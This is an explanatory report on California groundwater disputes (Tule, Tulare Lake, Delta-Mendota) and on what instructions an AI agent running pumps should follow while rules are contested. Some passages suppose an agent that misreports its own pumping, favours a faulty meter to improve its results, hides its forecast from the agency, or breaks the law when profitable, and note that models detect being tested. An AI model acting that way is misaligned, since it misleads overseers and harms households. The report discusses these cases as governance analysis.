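The fingerprints show only whether anyone altered the data later. If a meter reads 20% low, the false reading still gets a valid fingerprint. The coordinating program puts all the changes in order and enforces the rules, so whoever runs it has considerable power. Each user should keep its own copy of the record in case the operator loses or withholds entries.

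Qian and colleagues tested the protocol on tasks such as editing code and planning a trip. In one benchmark, three agents reviewed code in 27 seconds, compared with 132 seconds when a person coordinated them. This suggests that the protocol speeds up coordination, but it doesn't show that auditors would catch a dishonest pumper.

### Who should employ the monitor

Ostrom's principle that monitors should answer to the users is a starting point, but it doesn't specify which users. If the board employs the auditor, the auditor may have to criticise its own employer's instructions. If pumpers choose the auditor by votes weighted by their water, the company can dismiss anyone who looks too closely at its wells. If the agent's developer does the audit, it has a reason to find that its product works.

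In the example basin, it would be better for a committee to hire the auditor for a fixed term, with equal votes for the company, the farms, the town and household well owners. Only a court could dismiss the auditor early. Los Angeles pumpers used a similar safeguard when they let a judge appoint their watermaster. The auditor would also need the right to inspect meters without notice and to publish findings without the board's approval.

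Paying for this would be contentious. The state's oversight of six troubled basins costs an estimated $5.5 million a year. In 2025 its staff suggested charging small growers $5 per acre-foot and large ones $40, but withdrew the idea after objections, according to the Water Education Foundation. Verboon warned that landowners would not approve new local charges while the state was also charging $20 per acre-foot. A flat fee for the auditor would burden small farms, as the state's well fee did, so a charge per acre-foot would be fairer, as long as those who paid more did not get more control.

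### When the agent supplies its own evidence

The auditor's independence is of little use if the agent supplies all the figures. An agent that runs pumps and also reports their output could get credit for water that was never pumped, as some of the Santa Cruz optimiser's plans did. If such an agent learned from reported pumping, it might come to favour a well with a faulty meter simply because using that well improved its results.

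The auditor should therefore compare the meters with a source that the agent doesn't control. Suppose the company's agent reports 31,000 acre-feet, and a satellite estimate of the company's pumping could be wrong by up to 16%. If the estimate were 40,000, the company must have pumped at least 34,500, so the report would be false. If the estimate were 35,000, the company could have pumped anywhere from about 30,200 to 41,700, so the report could be true. Satellites can expose large false reports, but someone has to inspect the meter to catch small ones.

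Testing the agent before the agency uses it is also worthwhile, but AI models now often detect when they are being tested. The auditor therefore has to check real outcomes too. It could compare the agent's decisions with readings from wells whose data the agent never receives, and visit a random sample of households to ask whether their water still runs. Households could also report dry taps directly to the auditor, which would cover wells missing from the agent's data.

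## How groundwater limits are challenged in California

An auditor can show that a pumping limit is failing, but someone has to get the limit changed. In California, people challenge limits by arguing at hearings, suing the state, asking a court to settle their water rights or negotiating a new plan. Several of the largest current disputes began in 2023, when the Department of Water Resources found that the plans for six badly overdrafted subbasins were inadequate.

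### From state review to state limits

The state steps in gradually, according to the State Water Board's *Delta-Mendota Subbasin Staff Assessment* (2026).

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Department of Water Resources | The department approves a plan, gives the agencies 180 days to fix it, or finds it inadequate |
| Referral | Department of Water Resources | The department sends an inadequate plan to the State Water Board, whose staff work with the agencies on its faults |
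| Hearing | State Water Board | The board hears from the public and decides whether to put the subbasin on probation |
| Probation | State Water Board | Most pumpers must report to the state and pay it fees, while local agencies keep their powers |
| Interim plan | State Water Board | After at least a year of probation and another hearing, the board can limit pumping and fine users who exceed the limits |
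| Exit | State Water Board | The board returns the subbasin to the department once the agencies have fixed the faults |

A subbasin can return to the department's oversight at any point after referral, and the department then reviews its plan at least every five years. By April 2026, the board had put two of the six subbasins, Tulare Lake and Tule, on probation and returned the other four. The board had never adopted an interim plan.

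If the board limits pumping in Tule in April 2027, the earliest date now proposed, more than seven years will have passed since agencies there submitted their first plans in January 2020. The department found those plans incomplete in January 2022 and the revised versions inadequate in March 2023, according to Groundwater Exchange's *San Joaquin Valley*.

### The canal through the Tule subbasin

The Friant-Kern Canal carries river water through the Tule subbasin to farms and towns. SJV Water's *State readies for next phase in Tulare County pumping crackdown* reports that overpumping has sunk the land under a 33-mile stretch of the canal, and that rebuilding ten of those miles cost $350 million. When the State Water Board put Tule on probation on September 17, 2024, it estimated the damage at nearly half a billion dollars and cited a finding that more than 550 household wells could go dry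 if drought returned. By July 2026, its staff put the cost of repairing the canal at $797 million.

Probation at first drove the local agencies further apart. The board had criticised the Eastern Tule agency for letting the land keep sinking, and water districts began to leave the agency. The subbasin's six agencies eventually became twelve. One of them, Tule East, took over land the districts had left behind. SJV Water's *‘Brutal’ groundwater plan may be only path forward for Tulare County growers* reported that Tule East was expected to need to leave at least half its irrigated land unplanted.

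In July 2026, SJV Water reported "wild west" overpumping in the former Eastern Tule area, which still had no pumping rules. State pressure may therefore have temporarily made overpumping easier in one of the places where the state most wanted to stop it.

### Eight requests for an exemption

The board can excuse pumpers from reporting and fees if a local programme adequately manages the groundwater in their area. In 2024 it excused pumpers in two Tule agencies, Delano-Earlimart and Kern-Tulare, largely because those areas put at least as much water into the ground as they took out. Eight more agencies asked for the same exemption in September 2025.

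The State Water Board's *Review of Requests for Exclusion from Probationary Reporting and Fees, Tule Subbasin* (2026) compares how much water each area gained or lost. The figures exclude underground flow between areas, so pumping by an agency's neighbours does not count for or against it.

| Agency | Gain or loss, 1987–2024 (acre-feet per acre) | Gain or loss, 2020–2024 (acre-feet per acre) | Compliance with metering rules |
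|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Tule | −17.10 | +0.45 | 49% |
| Pixley | −50.03 | −5.28 | 53% |
| Tri-County | −25.91 | −4.80 | Not provided |
| Tea Pot Dome | −12.99 | −1.49 | Not provided |
| Terra Bella | +12.25 | +1.65 | 100% |
| Porterville | +15.21 | +6.04 | Not provided |
| Saucelito | −10.39 | −2.40 | 53% |
| Vandalia | +6.84 | +2.43 | No meters required |

Three of the eight areas have gained water since 1987, yet staff recommended refusing every request. They pointed out that the water budgets don't show how deep the water came from. Pumping from one layer of an aquifer can make the land sink, while pumping from another barely affects it. Where a farm has wells in several layers, only meters can show how much water came from each. Terra Bella reported that all its wells complied with its metering rules, but staff couldn't tell which wells the rules covered.

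Compliance with pumping limits was at least 91% in the five agencies that sent figures, but high compliance proves little if the limits are generous. Lower Tule and Pixley complained that Tri-County let one water district pump far too much from a small area and would act too late on sinking land. Tri-County replied that Lower Tule and Pixley let growers pump 550% to 600% of the sustainable yield.

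The board heard the requests in a five-hour session on April 21, 2026, according to the California Farm Bureau's *State Water Board Denies Tule Subbasin Relief Request* (2026). Up to $12 million in fees was at stake, Maven's Notebook noted. Growers and agencies told the board that local cuts were already a heavy financial burden. Deanna Jackson, Tri-County's director, said the agency had issued about $15 million in penalties and that owners had taken 4,000 acres out of irrigation, with another 9,000 to follow within five years. Jackson also described several bankruptcies, Agri-Pulse reported. Travis Millwee, who works for Lower Tule and Pixley, said that farmers who comply "should not be penalized twice".

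Jennifer Spaletta, a lawyer for several of the agencies, told the board that local penalties for overpumping exceeded $1,300 an acre-foot. The Water Code caps the fine at $500, so the higher figure presumably includes other charges. Spaletta also objected that agencies had learned of major disagreements only when staff published their report.

The board unanimously refused all eight requests, but its chair, Joaquin Esquivel, supported the agencies' proposal to write a single plan for the whole subbasin. The growers' losses were serious, but the board also had to judge whether the cuts were large enough and in the right places to stop the land from sinking, and the agencies had too few meters to show that they were.

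### The proposed pumping ban

On July 16, 2026, state staff met Tule's water managers to explain what an interim plan might contain. The first phase would ban pumping within two miles of the canal, with exceptions for human health and safety, and could set a schedule for cuts elsewhere. A later phase would reduce pumping across the subbasin to protect infrastructure and household wells.

The fee would also rise from $20 to $35 an acre-foot, according to SJV Water's *State poised to nix pumping along Friant-Kern Canal in Tulare County*. If the per-well charge stayed the same, a farm pumping 600 acre-feet from two wells would owe $21,600 a year instead of $12,600. In *Tule Subbasin Loses Exclusion Requests as State Probation Fees Advance* (2026), a walnut growers' magazine reported that Lower Tule's staff thought the plan could limit growers to less than 0.25 acre-feet per acre.

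In early July, managers had expected a draft in summer 2027 and a vote later that year. At the meeting, staff moved both dates up. Under the new timetable, the board would release a draft in January 2027, notify pumpers in February, publish a final draft in March and vote in April. The ban could take effect once the board approved it.

Two days before the meeting, Sean Geivet, manager of the Porterville agency, had said such a ban would never happen. Alex Peltzer, who manages Lower Tule and Pixley, warned afterwards that the ban would begin as citrus and pistachio orchards near the canal were entering their growing season. Eric Quinley of Delano-Earlimart partly sided with the state, calling this the last chance for local people to write a plan and keep control.

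Local managers were already talking with the Friant Water Authority, which runs the Friant-Kern Canal, about ending pumping within two or three miles of the canal, so much of the disagreement seems to be about timing, compensation and control. In October, work began on a project meant to reduce pumping near the canal (McEwen, 2026, *Project to reduce groundwater pumping near Friant-Kern Canal*).

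The agencies can still avoid the interim plan by fixing their own plans first. Eleven of the twelve are working on a joint plan, but they intend to submit it in June 2027, two months after the board's likely vote.

A ban on pumping beside the canal would restrict growers near the damage, whether or not they caused it. Porterville has a lot of land along the canal, but its area has gained more water than it has lost since 1987. Its agency, along with Saucelito and Terra Bella, has complained that pumping elsewhere in the subbasin lowers their groundwater.

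### The Tulare Lake lawsuit

On April 16, 2024, the neighbouring Tulare Lake subbasin became the first that the state had put on probation. The Kings County Farm Bureau, which represents growers, sued the following month, arguing that the board had exceeded its authority and failed to give landowners proper notice.

In July 2024, a temporary order stopped the state from collecting pumping data and fees. In September, Judge Kathy Ciuffini replaced it with a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement until the court decides the case. Hampton reports in *Order prevents enforcement actions in groundwater case* that Ciuffini ruled the state Water Board had broken the laws on making regulations and had made unachievable demands of local managers. SJV Water's *Kings County judge rules against state Water Board in high-stakes groundwater case* adds that she faulted the board for not publicly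 adopting regulations with clear directions.

On October 29, 2025, the Fifth District Court of Appeal threw out the injunction. It also found that Ciuffini should have dismissed three of the Farm Bureau's claims, but let the central ones continue, including the claim that the board had exceeded its authority.

SJV Water's *Appellate court tanks injunction that had held off state groundwater intervention* describes how state staff stopped working with local managers while the case went on. Some agencies still registered wells, set pumping limits and fined growers who exceeded them. The Mid-Kings River agency collapsed amid accusations of secrecy, and the county took a leading role in rebuilding it with a strong growers' advisory group. KVPR (2025) reported that two other agencies in the county were soon preparing to fight over how much farmers could pump. By June 2026, the divisions between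 agencies there were easing.

The injunction only postponed the requirements for growers. After the appeal, the State Water Board required them to report their pumping from July 15, 2024, onwards and to pay fees on it. The state couldn't have limited their pumping without an interim plan anyway, but it lost more than a year in which its staff could have helped the agencies fix their plans.

On August 12, 2026, the trial court issued a narrower injunction. It blocks probation only in the territories of the Tri-County and Southwest Kings agencies, and only while the case is pending. Both sides argued the case before Judge Burns on October 6 and 7. Burns did not say when to expect a decision, and none had come by October 12, when Lopez reported on the case.

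### Well-run agencies with badly run neighbours

The Farm Bureau also argued that the board should have spared two agencies under SGMA's "good actor" clause, which can exempt part of a subbasin from probation altogether. The Tule agencies' applications asked only for relief from reporting and fees. The appeal court agreed that the board should have assessed the two agencies separately instead of judging the whole subbasin at once. Because the court published its opinion, agencies elsewhere can cite it to support a separate assessment, but they still have to show that they manage their groundwater well.

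There is a good case for such exemptions. A grower in one agency has no vote in a neighboring agency and can't make its board cut pumping. Growers also have less reason to accept deep cuts if they will pay the same state fees as growers who don't accept them.

Even when an agency manages its groundwater carefully, heavy pumping in a neighboring area can draw water away and leave households without a supply. Charging fees to the careful agency's growers won't prevent this, but the state needs pumping records from both areas to trace the cause. Waiving the fees while still requiring reports would treat those growers more fairly and give the state the records it needs.

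The board also considers whether exempting an agency from probation would slow progress in the rest of the subbasin. An exempt agency has less to gain from a joint plan, but its neighbours may need its cooperation to write one.

Tri-County has land in both the Tule and Tulare Lake subbasins. The board refused to exempt it in Tule in April 2026, but a judge protected its Tulare Lake territory in August. These decisions don't necessarily conflict, because the board was judging how well the agency managed groundwater, while the court was deciding what should happen until it ruled on the lawsuit.

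### How 23 agencies agreed on one plan

The Delta-Mendota subbasin, on the west side of the San Joaquin Valley, covers about 765,000 acres in six counties. In 2020 its 23 agencies submitted six separate plans. The department asked for changes in January 2022 and found the new versions inadequate in March 2023. The agencies had used different data and methods, had not calculated the overdraft, and had no common definition of how much the land could sink before the sinking counted as excessive.

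The agencies released a single draft plan in May 2024 and adopted it in July. In it, they estimate that users can sustainably pump 332,500 acre-feet a year, and that overdraft averages 140,000. The agencies work in seven groups, each of which sets limits for its own pumpers and has a plan for cutting pumping further if water levels fall, land sinks or water quality gets worse. The agencies also agreed to a programme to help people whose drinking-water wells are harmed.

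This arrangement probably made it easier for the agencies to agree. They had to accept common figures and goals, but each group kept control over how to divide the cuts among its own users. The subbasin also gets most of its water from rivers and canals, which gives many growers an alternative to groundwater. Imported water had made cuts easier to accept near Los Angeles for the same reason.

The board's staff concluded in March 2026 that the agencies had substantially fixed the faults. On April 7, after comments from an environmental law group and two water districts, the board voted unanimously to return the subbasin to the department (State Water Board, 2026). The board had never put Delta-Mendota on probation, so its growers avoided the state's probation fees.

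The agencies have yet to show that the plan works. Pumping in Delta-Mendota varies with the weather. It fell from about 563,900 acre-feet in the dry 2022 water year to 231,000 in the wet year that followed, so a few wet years could make weak limits look successful. The California Department of Water Resources has since begun reviewing an amended plan and opened a 75-day comment period, but the subbasin kept its "inadequate" status when the review began.

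### Where household well owners stand

Growers and agencies in these disputes mostly argue that the state is too strict or too hasty, while advocates for household well owners want it to do more. Justine Massey and Tien Tran of the Community Water Center, which campaigns for safe drinking water, said the state should limit pumping because thousands of household wells had gone dry. They also warned that wealthy growers can afford to pay fines and keep pumping, Courthouse News reported.

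The state's proposal for Tule would help these households, but perhaps not soon, because staff want to deal with the canal first. Their options for protecting drinking water, such as identifying wells at risk and restricting pumping where it harms them, would come later in a fuller plan. A pumping ban near the canal could still help nearby households by letting the water table recover.

An interim plan also would not pay to repair wells or replace lost water. The local agencies keep their powers and duties during state intervention, so a family whose well fails would still depend on a local programme. The July meeting was closed to the public, and even to the agencies' lawyers and consultants, so households could not hear the state explain any of this. Michael Knight, who manages the Porterville Irrigation District's agency, thought an open meeting would have been better because growers could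 have heard the state's directions for themselves.

### Going to court over water rights

A landowner can also ask a court to decide who has a right to the water. San Luis Obispo County limited pumping from the Paso Robles basin in 2013, and more than 800 property owners joined to defend their rights. The fight lasted 12 years (Velie, 2026, *Land owners win legal battle over Paso Robles basin water rights*). In September 2026 a judge ruled that water districts can't charge these owners for using the groundwater under their land (Velie, 2026, *Hundreds of San Luis Obispo County residents win quiet title lawsuit*).

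The case shows that small owners can sustain a very long lawsuit if enough of them share the cost. It may also leave other users paying more, because someone still has to fund the basin's management.

An adjudication goes further and fixes how much everyone may pump. Fortune's *California groundwater fight pits small farmers against carrot giants* (2023) describes one such case between small farmers and large carrot companies in the Cuyama Valley, northwest of Los Angeles. One of the companies, Grimmway, said it had installed more efficient sprinklers and was farming less than a third of its 20 square miles there. The argument for going to court was that a judge would be a neutral referee. But small farmers have to defend their share in a case others may have started, against companies that can spread legal costs over far more land.

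The threat of a lawsuit can be enough to make an agency reconsider a groundwater limit. In May 2026, a Kings County agency considered avoiding a lawsuit by dropping a restriction on moving groundwater out of its area, according to Maven's Notebook. A household with a shallow well can rarely make a credible threat to sue.

### Cost, delay and continued pumping

The table compares these routes using times from actual cases. The last column shows how far the water table in the example basin would fall in that time if overdraft kept lowering it six feet a year.

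| Route | Who can afford it | Time taken | Pumping meanwhile | Fall in the example basin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Anyone can speak, but agencies need staff and data to make a strong case | 7 months for the Tule exemption requests | Continues under local limits, if there are any | 3.5 feet |
| Lawsuit against the state | Organised groups that can raise large sums | 29 months in Tulare Lake, with no final ruling by mid-October 2026 | Continues under local limits, if there are any | 14.5 feet |
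| Court case over water rights | Large users, or many small ones together | 12 years in Paso Robles and 18 in the West Basin | Often continues until the parties settle or a judge rules | 72 to 108 feet |
| Renegotiation | Agencies that can pay for consultants and studies | 14 months to a joint draft in Delta-Mendota, 37 to leave state intervention | Continues under the old limits until new ones start | 18.5 feet |

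The Kings County Farm Bureau (2024) spent more than $170,000 within about three months of suing, and late the next year it was trying to raise at least $1.5 million, Maven's Notebook reported. Renegotiation is also expensive. Tule's agencies are spending millions of dollars on their new plan, although they can spread the cost across many users.

Suppose a household in the example basin has 20 feet of water above its pump. After a renegotiation as long as Delta-Mendota's, only 1.5 feet would remain, and the well would go dry less than a third of the way through a case as long as the one in Paso Robles. A grower with a deep well could keep pumping throughout, so delay would hurt the household much more, even if both eventually got a fair decision.

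A temporary limit can reduce that difference. The West Basin's pumpers began cutting back under an interim agreement in 1954, seven years before a judge made their settlement binding. They could keep arguing about their permanent rights while the water table recovered.

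## What an agent should do while the rules are disputed

Many disputed basins have no interim agreement like the West Basin's, but an AI agent that runs pumps still has to act every night. Its designers must decide in advance what it does when people disagree about a rule or expect the rule to change. If the orchard company in the example basin had an agent running its wells, it could give the agent any of four instructions, each based on different assumptions.

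### Four instructions and what they assume

**Serve the owner within the law.** *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of this instruction, in which agents are loyal to their principals but refuse illegal orders. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever they expect it to be worthwhile. A henchman working for the town would accept the $500 fine and keep pumping, while a law-following agent would stop at the limit.

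The main argument for this instruction is legitimacy. Elected legislatures pass laws and courts settle what they mean, while a developer's ethical principles come from a few people at one company. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines the proposal and traces it to the ordinary law on people who act for others. They must obey the law themselves, so an employer can't profit by having them harm strangers. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case is strongest for agents that governments use, because officials are often immune from lawsuits. They are unsure whether the law should require the same of private agents like the company's.

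An agent could follow the groundwater agency's current rule. This assumes that the agency has authority until another body takes it away, and that everyone benefits from knowing which limit applies. A single limit is also easier to check than "the law", which includes water rights, state orders and court rulings. But the argument from legitimacy is weaker here, because a board that only landowners elect may have set the limit.

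Obeying a rule exactly could also change its effect. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that scholars discussed this risk for laws whose drafters never expected full enforcement. Suppose an agency sets the company's limit at 30,000 acre-feet because it expects growers to go over by 5%. An agent that never goes over would pump 1,500 acre-feet less than the agency had planned for.

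**Pursuing the welfare of everyone affected** assumes that someone can measure and compare people's welfare, and that people will accept an agent's estimate of it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt both. They argue that people often can't rank their own options on one scale, let alone compare their gains with a stranger's. They also warn that a system built to maximise everyone's welfare would concentrate power in whoever controls it. They are mainly criticising the idea of a single AI system serving all of humanity, and the calculation would be much easier for one basin. But the company would have little reason to buy an agent that might give its water away.

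An agent could advise without deciding. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant, among other things, doesn't pretend to know which option is best when options are hard to compare, but helps the person make an informed choice. This assumes that a person is available and will think about the neighbours. A pump is either on or off while its owner sleeps, so even an agent that only advises needs a default.

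### Standards that the affected people would accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an alternative to adding up welfare, in which the people an AI system affects negotiate standards for its particular job. The agent would serve its user within those standards, much as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. People would have to agree only on these limits, not on a ranking of every possible outcome.

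When people haven't agreed on standards, an agent could follow the ones they would have agreed to. Each person can run their own agent if its actions barely affect anyone else. Disagreement is most dangerous when an agent seriously harms others, as one that manages pumping in an overdrafted basin can. For such cases, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can only hope that people will negotiate minimum safety standards.

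Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, try to make hypothetical agreement practical. *Contractualism* is the view that people with different values should follow principles they would agree to under fair conditions. Working out such an agreement takes effort, so an agent would apply a simple rule in routine cases and simulate a negotiation when the situation is unusual or the stakes are high. In one version, it chooses the method with the highest value of

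Expected value of (Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ) − *C*

Here Δ*u* is a person's gain compared with having no agreement, and *C* is the cost of using the method, including the cost of asking people what they want. The Nash bargaining rule maximizes the product of the gains. Someone still has to decide how much cost a larger product justifies. With two parties, switching from thousands of dollars to dollars makes the product a million times larger but the cost only a thousand times larger, so an expensive negotiation could look worthwhile just because the units changed.

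The researchers tested four language models on 240 cases in which an agent might break a common rule, such as one against opening an absent colleague's protected file. Breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved in half the cases, and would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone in the rest. The models did almost perfectly on the cases where only the rule-breaker would benefit. When everyone would benefit, they often failed if told to reason from rules, but were nearly always right if told to simulate a negotiation, which also produced the most text. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between on accuracy and length.

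This is weak evidence about managing groundwater. The researchers treated the result of an ideal negotiation as the correct answer, which favoured the models that simulated one. Their difficult cases also had a solution that was good for everyone, which may not exist when users must cut their pumping by a third.

### How the instructions differ in practice

The table shows what the company's agent would do under each instruction in four kinds of dispute.

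| Dispute | Serve the owner within the law | Follow the agency's rule | Pursue everyone's welfare | Advise without deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pumping ban will start next spring | Pumps extra now if that helps the company | Pumps up to today's limit, if there is one | Pumps extra only if the gain exceeds the damage | Shows the owner the gain and the damage |
| A court suspends enforcement on one side of a boundary | Moves pumping to the cheaper side | Keeps to the local limit on each side | Pumps where it does least harm | Explains what the court has suspended |
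| A lawful threshold will let household wells go dry | Pumps unless another law forbids it | Pumps until the water reaches the threshold | Pumps if the gain exceeds the households' loss | Warns the owner |
| The agent's forecast contradicts the agency's | Keeps to the limit but plans around its own forecast | Uses the agency's forecast | Acts on its own forecast | Reports both forecasts |

### A ban that starts next spring

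The ban state staff have proposed near the Friant-Kern Canal could begin soon after a vote in April 2027. Suppose the company has wells there. It could pump an extra 2,000 acre-feet this winter and store the water in ponds and soil. The water would be worth $200,000 to the company, but pumping it would do $500,000 of damage to the canal.

An agent that serves its owner within the law would pump the water, because no law yet forbids it. An agent that follows the local rule might do the same. In July 2026, part of the Tule subbasin had no pumping rules, so such an agent would have had no limit to follow there.

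*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) examines how to make agents respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. But a proposed ban is not yet a law, and the board may change or reject it. If agents obeyed every proposal, officials could limit pumping without a vote.

Levine and colleagues suggest imagining what would happen if everyone acted the same way, a test that doesn't depend on the ban's legal status. If every grower near the canal pumped extra this winter, the land could sink further before the ban began. A sensible default would therefore let the agent keep watering this season's crop but not pump more just to get ahead of the ban. The owner could overrule this default after seeing the estimated damage, and would then be responsible for the choice.

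### A court order that stops at a boundary

In August 2026 a court blocked state probation in the areas of two Tulare Lake agencies but not in the rest of the subbasin. Suppose the company has wells on both sides of such a boundary. It could avoid $200,000 a year in state fees by moving 10,000 acre-feet of pumping to the exempt side. The basin would lose the same amount of water, but households near the wells that pump more might lose their supply.

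The agent would have to read the order carefully, because it leaves local pumping limits in place. The state could also demand back fees later, as it did when an earlier order was overturned. The agent should therefore keep recording meter readings on both sides and advise the company to set the $200,000 aside.

Kolt and colleagues ask which law should apply to agents that work across borders: that of the place where the agent operates, where its servers are, where its owner is or where the affected people live. For a pumping limit, the obvious choice is the law where the well is, but the households the well harms may be across the border.

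O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would rule when the law is unclear. The agent would have to ignore illegitimate ways of winning, such as bribing a judge or hiding evidence. In the Tulare Lake case, such a prediction would have been little help for a long time. The growers sued in May 2024. More than two years later, Solis (2026) reported in *Kings County judge considering whether to advance groundwater lawsuit* that a judge was still deciding whether the case could move to its next phase.

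They also worry that one judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once, and suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges hear such cases. In a basin, a ruling could lead hundreds of agents to move their pumping the same day. If agents had to wait 30 days before moving pumping across a boundary, the agencies would have time to check which wells were at risk.

### A lawful limit that lets wells go dry

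Suppose the company could pump another 1,000 acre-feet without crossing the agency's threshold. The water is worth $400,000 to the company, but pumping it would dry up ten household wells that cost $30,000 each to deepen.

The agency's rule allows this, but it is not the only law that applies. California's groundwater law leaves existing water rights unchanged, so the households might have a claim of their own. O'Keefe and colleagues also say that agents should follow basic tort law, which makes people pay for some of the harm they cause. An agent told to stay within the law might therefore need to be more careful than one told only to follow the agency's limit.

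An agent concerned for everyone's welfare would not necessarily save the wells. If it measures welfare in dollars, it pumps, because the company's $400,000 gain outweighs the households' $300,000 loss. Pumping raises the total even if the company pays the households nothing.

A simulated negotiation could leave the households compensated or uncompensated, depending on the rule it starts from, so whoever chooses that rule settles most of the dispute before the agent begins to reason. If the company needs the households' consent to dry up their wells, it could pay them $350,000, and each side would come out $50,000 ahead. If the company may pump freely, the households would have to offer it at least $400,000 to stop. They would save only $300,000, so there is no deal, and the wells go dry without compensation.

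Kolt and colleagues treat obeying the law as a minimum standard. They recognise that a lawful rule can harm people who have too little political power to change it, but warn that agents choosing which laws to follow could undermine the rule of law. That danger is smaller here, because a threshold permits the company to pump but doesn't require it to. An agent that leaves the water in the ground breaks no rule, though it earns less for its owner.

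The agent could therefore refuse to do the extra pumping until the affected households have a replacement supply. Few companies would choose such an agent if their competitors didn't have to, so the agency would probably need to require every company's agent to do the same.

### Two forecasts that disagree

Suppose the agency expects the current limit to keep the water ten feet above the households' pumps, while the company's agent expects the water to fall two feet below them. If the agent served only its owner, it could obey the limit, keep its forecast secret and have the company's pumps lowered early. But it would ignore evidence that might help save the wells if it used only the agency's forecast.

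Letting the agent act on its own forecast is risky too. The optimiser in Santa Cruz gave its best scores to plans that relied on water the wells couldn't deliver. The company would also be tempted to choose an agent whose forecasts justified more pumping. O'Keefe and colleagues similarly warn that an agent that acted on highly unusual legal conclusions could threaten the stability of the legal system.

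A one-way rule would reduce these risks. The agent could use its own forecast to pump less than the limit but never more, and it would have to send the forecast and data to the agency. If the forecast were wrong, the company would lose some income but no household would lose its water.

This would not work for an agent that advises the agency itself, because a lower limit takes water from other people. That agent should show the board both forecasts and what each implies for every group of users. The board could then compare the forecasts with readings from the next few seasons to learn which to trust.

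### A default for the meantime

None of the four instructions is enough alone, but they can be combined. The agent would obey the strictest lawful limit in force and otherwise serve its owner. It would tell the owner and the agency when it expected to harm others, and it would need a person's approval before increasing its pumping in response to a dispute.

O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues describe a more ambitious proposal in which an agent would owe legal duties to many people, possibly including the general public. This fits a shared aquifer better than loyalty to one owner. But the agent would have to balance those duties, and the company and the households would disagree about how. The agent would need less judgement to follow fixed limits and a duty to warn.

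### When the damage is permanent

Land that sinks stays sunk, so waiting can be worthwhile even when pumping now has a positive expected value.

Let *B* be the benefit of pumping now, *D* the permanent damage it might cause and *p* the chance of that damage. If the company waits a year for a survey, it keeps a share *k* of the benefit and pumps only if the survey finds no danger. Assuming the survey is reliable, the two choices are worth

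Pump now: *B* − *pD*

Wait: *k*(1 − *p*)*B*

Suppose the benefit is $1 million and there is a 20% chance of $4 million in damage. Pumping now is worth $200,000 on average. If half the benefit would survive a year's delay, waiting is worth $400,000. But if the trees would die without water and only a tenth of the benefit would survive, waiting is worth $80,000. Waiting is better only when *k*, the share of the benefit that survives the delay, is above 0.25.

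Growers can suffer lasting losses too. A dead orchard takes years to replace, and a bankrupt family may never get its farm back. The survey might also miss damage that appears later, since clay sinks slowly. The company's agent would have no reason to make this calculation if it counted only the company's share of the damage.

Levine and colleagues argue that users should not be able to steer an agent into harming others severely or permanently. That is a good reason for the company's agent to be more cautious than the rule requires. It could pause any extra pumping on land that is at risk of sinking, tell the owner and the agency why, and resume after a set period unless someone with authority extended the pause. The pause would relieve the clay beneath the company's own wells even if, as the company might object, competitors pumped the water instead.

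When an agent sets limits for an agency, its caution would restrict other people, so it should warn officials and propose an emergency rule but leave the decision to them. Even officials need a clear legal basis for such limits. Property owners fought the Paso Robles limits for 12 years, and Velie notes that those limits were imposed without a legal finding of overdraft.

Arizona offers an example of more moderate caution. *Court sides with Arizona in key ruling for groundwater regulation* (Fischer, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the state's Court of Appeals upheld the water department's power to block expanded irrigation in certain areas on its own authority. Blocking expansion keeps new demand from making a shortage worse and takes no water from crops already in the ground. It doesn't end existing overdraft, so it suits a dispute lasting months better than one lasting decades.

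### How people could challenge the agent

Even a cautious agent will make mistakes, and the people it affects need a quicker remedy than a lawsuit. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it reckless to wait for a solution to the legal problems of advanced AI, and naive to assume that the legal system will adapt by itself. An agency whose AI agent sets pumping limits could adopt seven procedures, all of which have precedents in groundwater management.

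| Procedure | Groundwater precedent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the agent's objective | Groundwater plans state their minimum thresholds | Users learn which figures are worth misreporting |
| Give notice before a change | Agencies must hold a public hearing before they adopt a plan | Users have time to pump more before the change |
| Give affected people standing, the right to bring a challenge | Anyone may speak at a state hearing on probation | Staff have more objections to answer, and some users will object just to cause delay |
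| Name an official who must answer | A watermaster, whom the court could replace, oversaw pumping near Los Angeles | The agency has to pay someone with enough time and skill to disagree with the agent |
| Allow an independent recalculation | State engineers calculated the Raymond Basin's yield for the court | Experts need time, money and access to private data |
| Apply a fallback rule during an appeal | West Basin users followed an interim agreement from 1954 | Someone loses water or income under a rule that may prove wrong |
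| Set an expiry date | A board in the Main San Gabriel Basin sets the yield every year | Growers find it harder to plan for trees that live for decades |

The agent's full instructions should be published, not just a summary. Kolt and colleagues propose giving outsiders access to the documents that define how an AI system should behave, with trade secrets removed if necessary. A household could then see, for instance, whether its well appears in the agent's objective.

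They also stress the value of requiring decision-makers to give reasons, because the public can rarely watch decisions as they happen. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues describe the argument graph, which makes an AI system's reasons easier to check by laying out each step from the facts and legal rules to a conclusion. A farmer could challenge one weak step without understanding the whole model.

The named official must have the power to suspend a limit, not just to apologise for it. The agency should also choose the fallback rule before any dispute begins, because once one has begun, each side will want the rule that favours it. The fallback should apply automatically when a limit expires, because otherwise the basin could be left without any limit.

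The whole process would take 104 days if the agency gave 30 days' notice of a change, the official had 14 days to answer an objection and outside experts had 60 days to repeat the calculation. In the example basin, the water table would fall about 1.7 feet in that time if overdraft continued, compared with 72 feet during a case as long as the one in Paso Robles. A household with little water above its pump might still need the fallback rule to protect it.

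If the challenge succeeds, someone also has to correct the result. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that courts can already set aside arbitrary decisions by government agencies and suggest a similar rule for decisions by AI agents that break the law. The agency would also have to subtract any excess pumping from the next year's allocation and pay for any wells that had gone dry.

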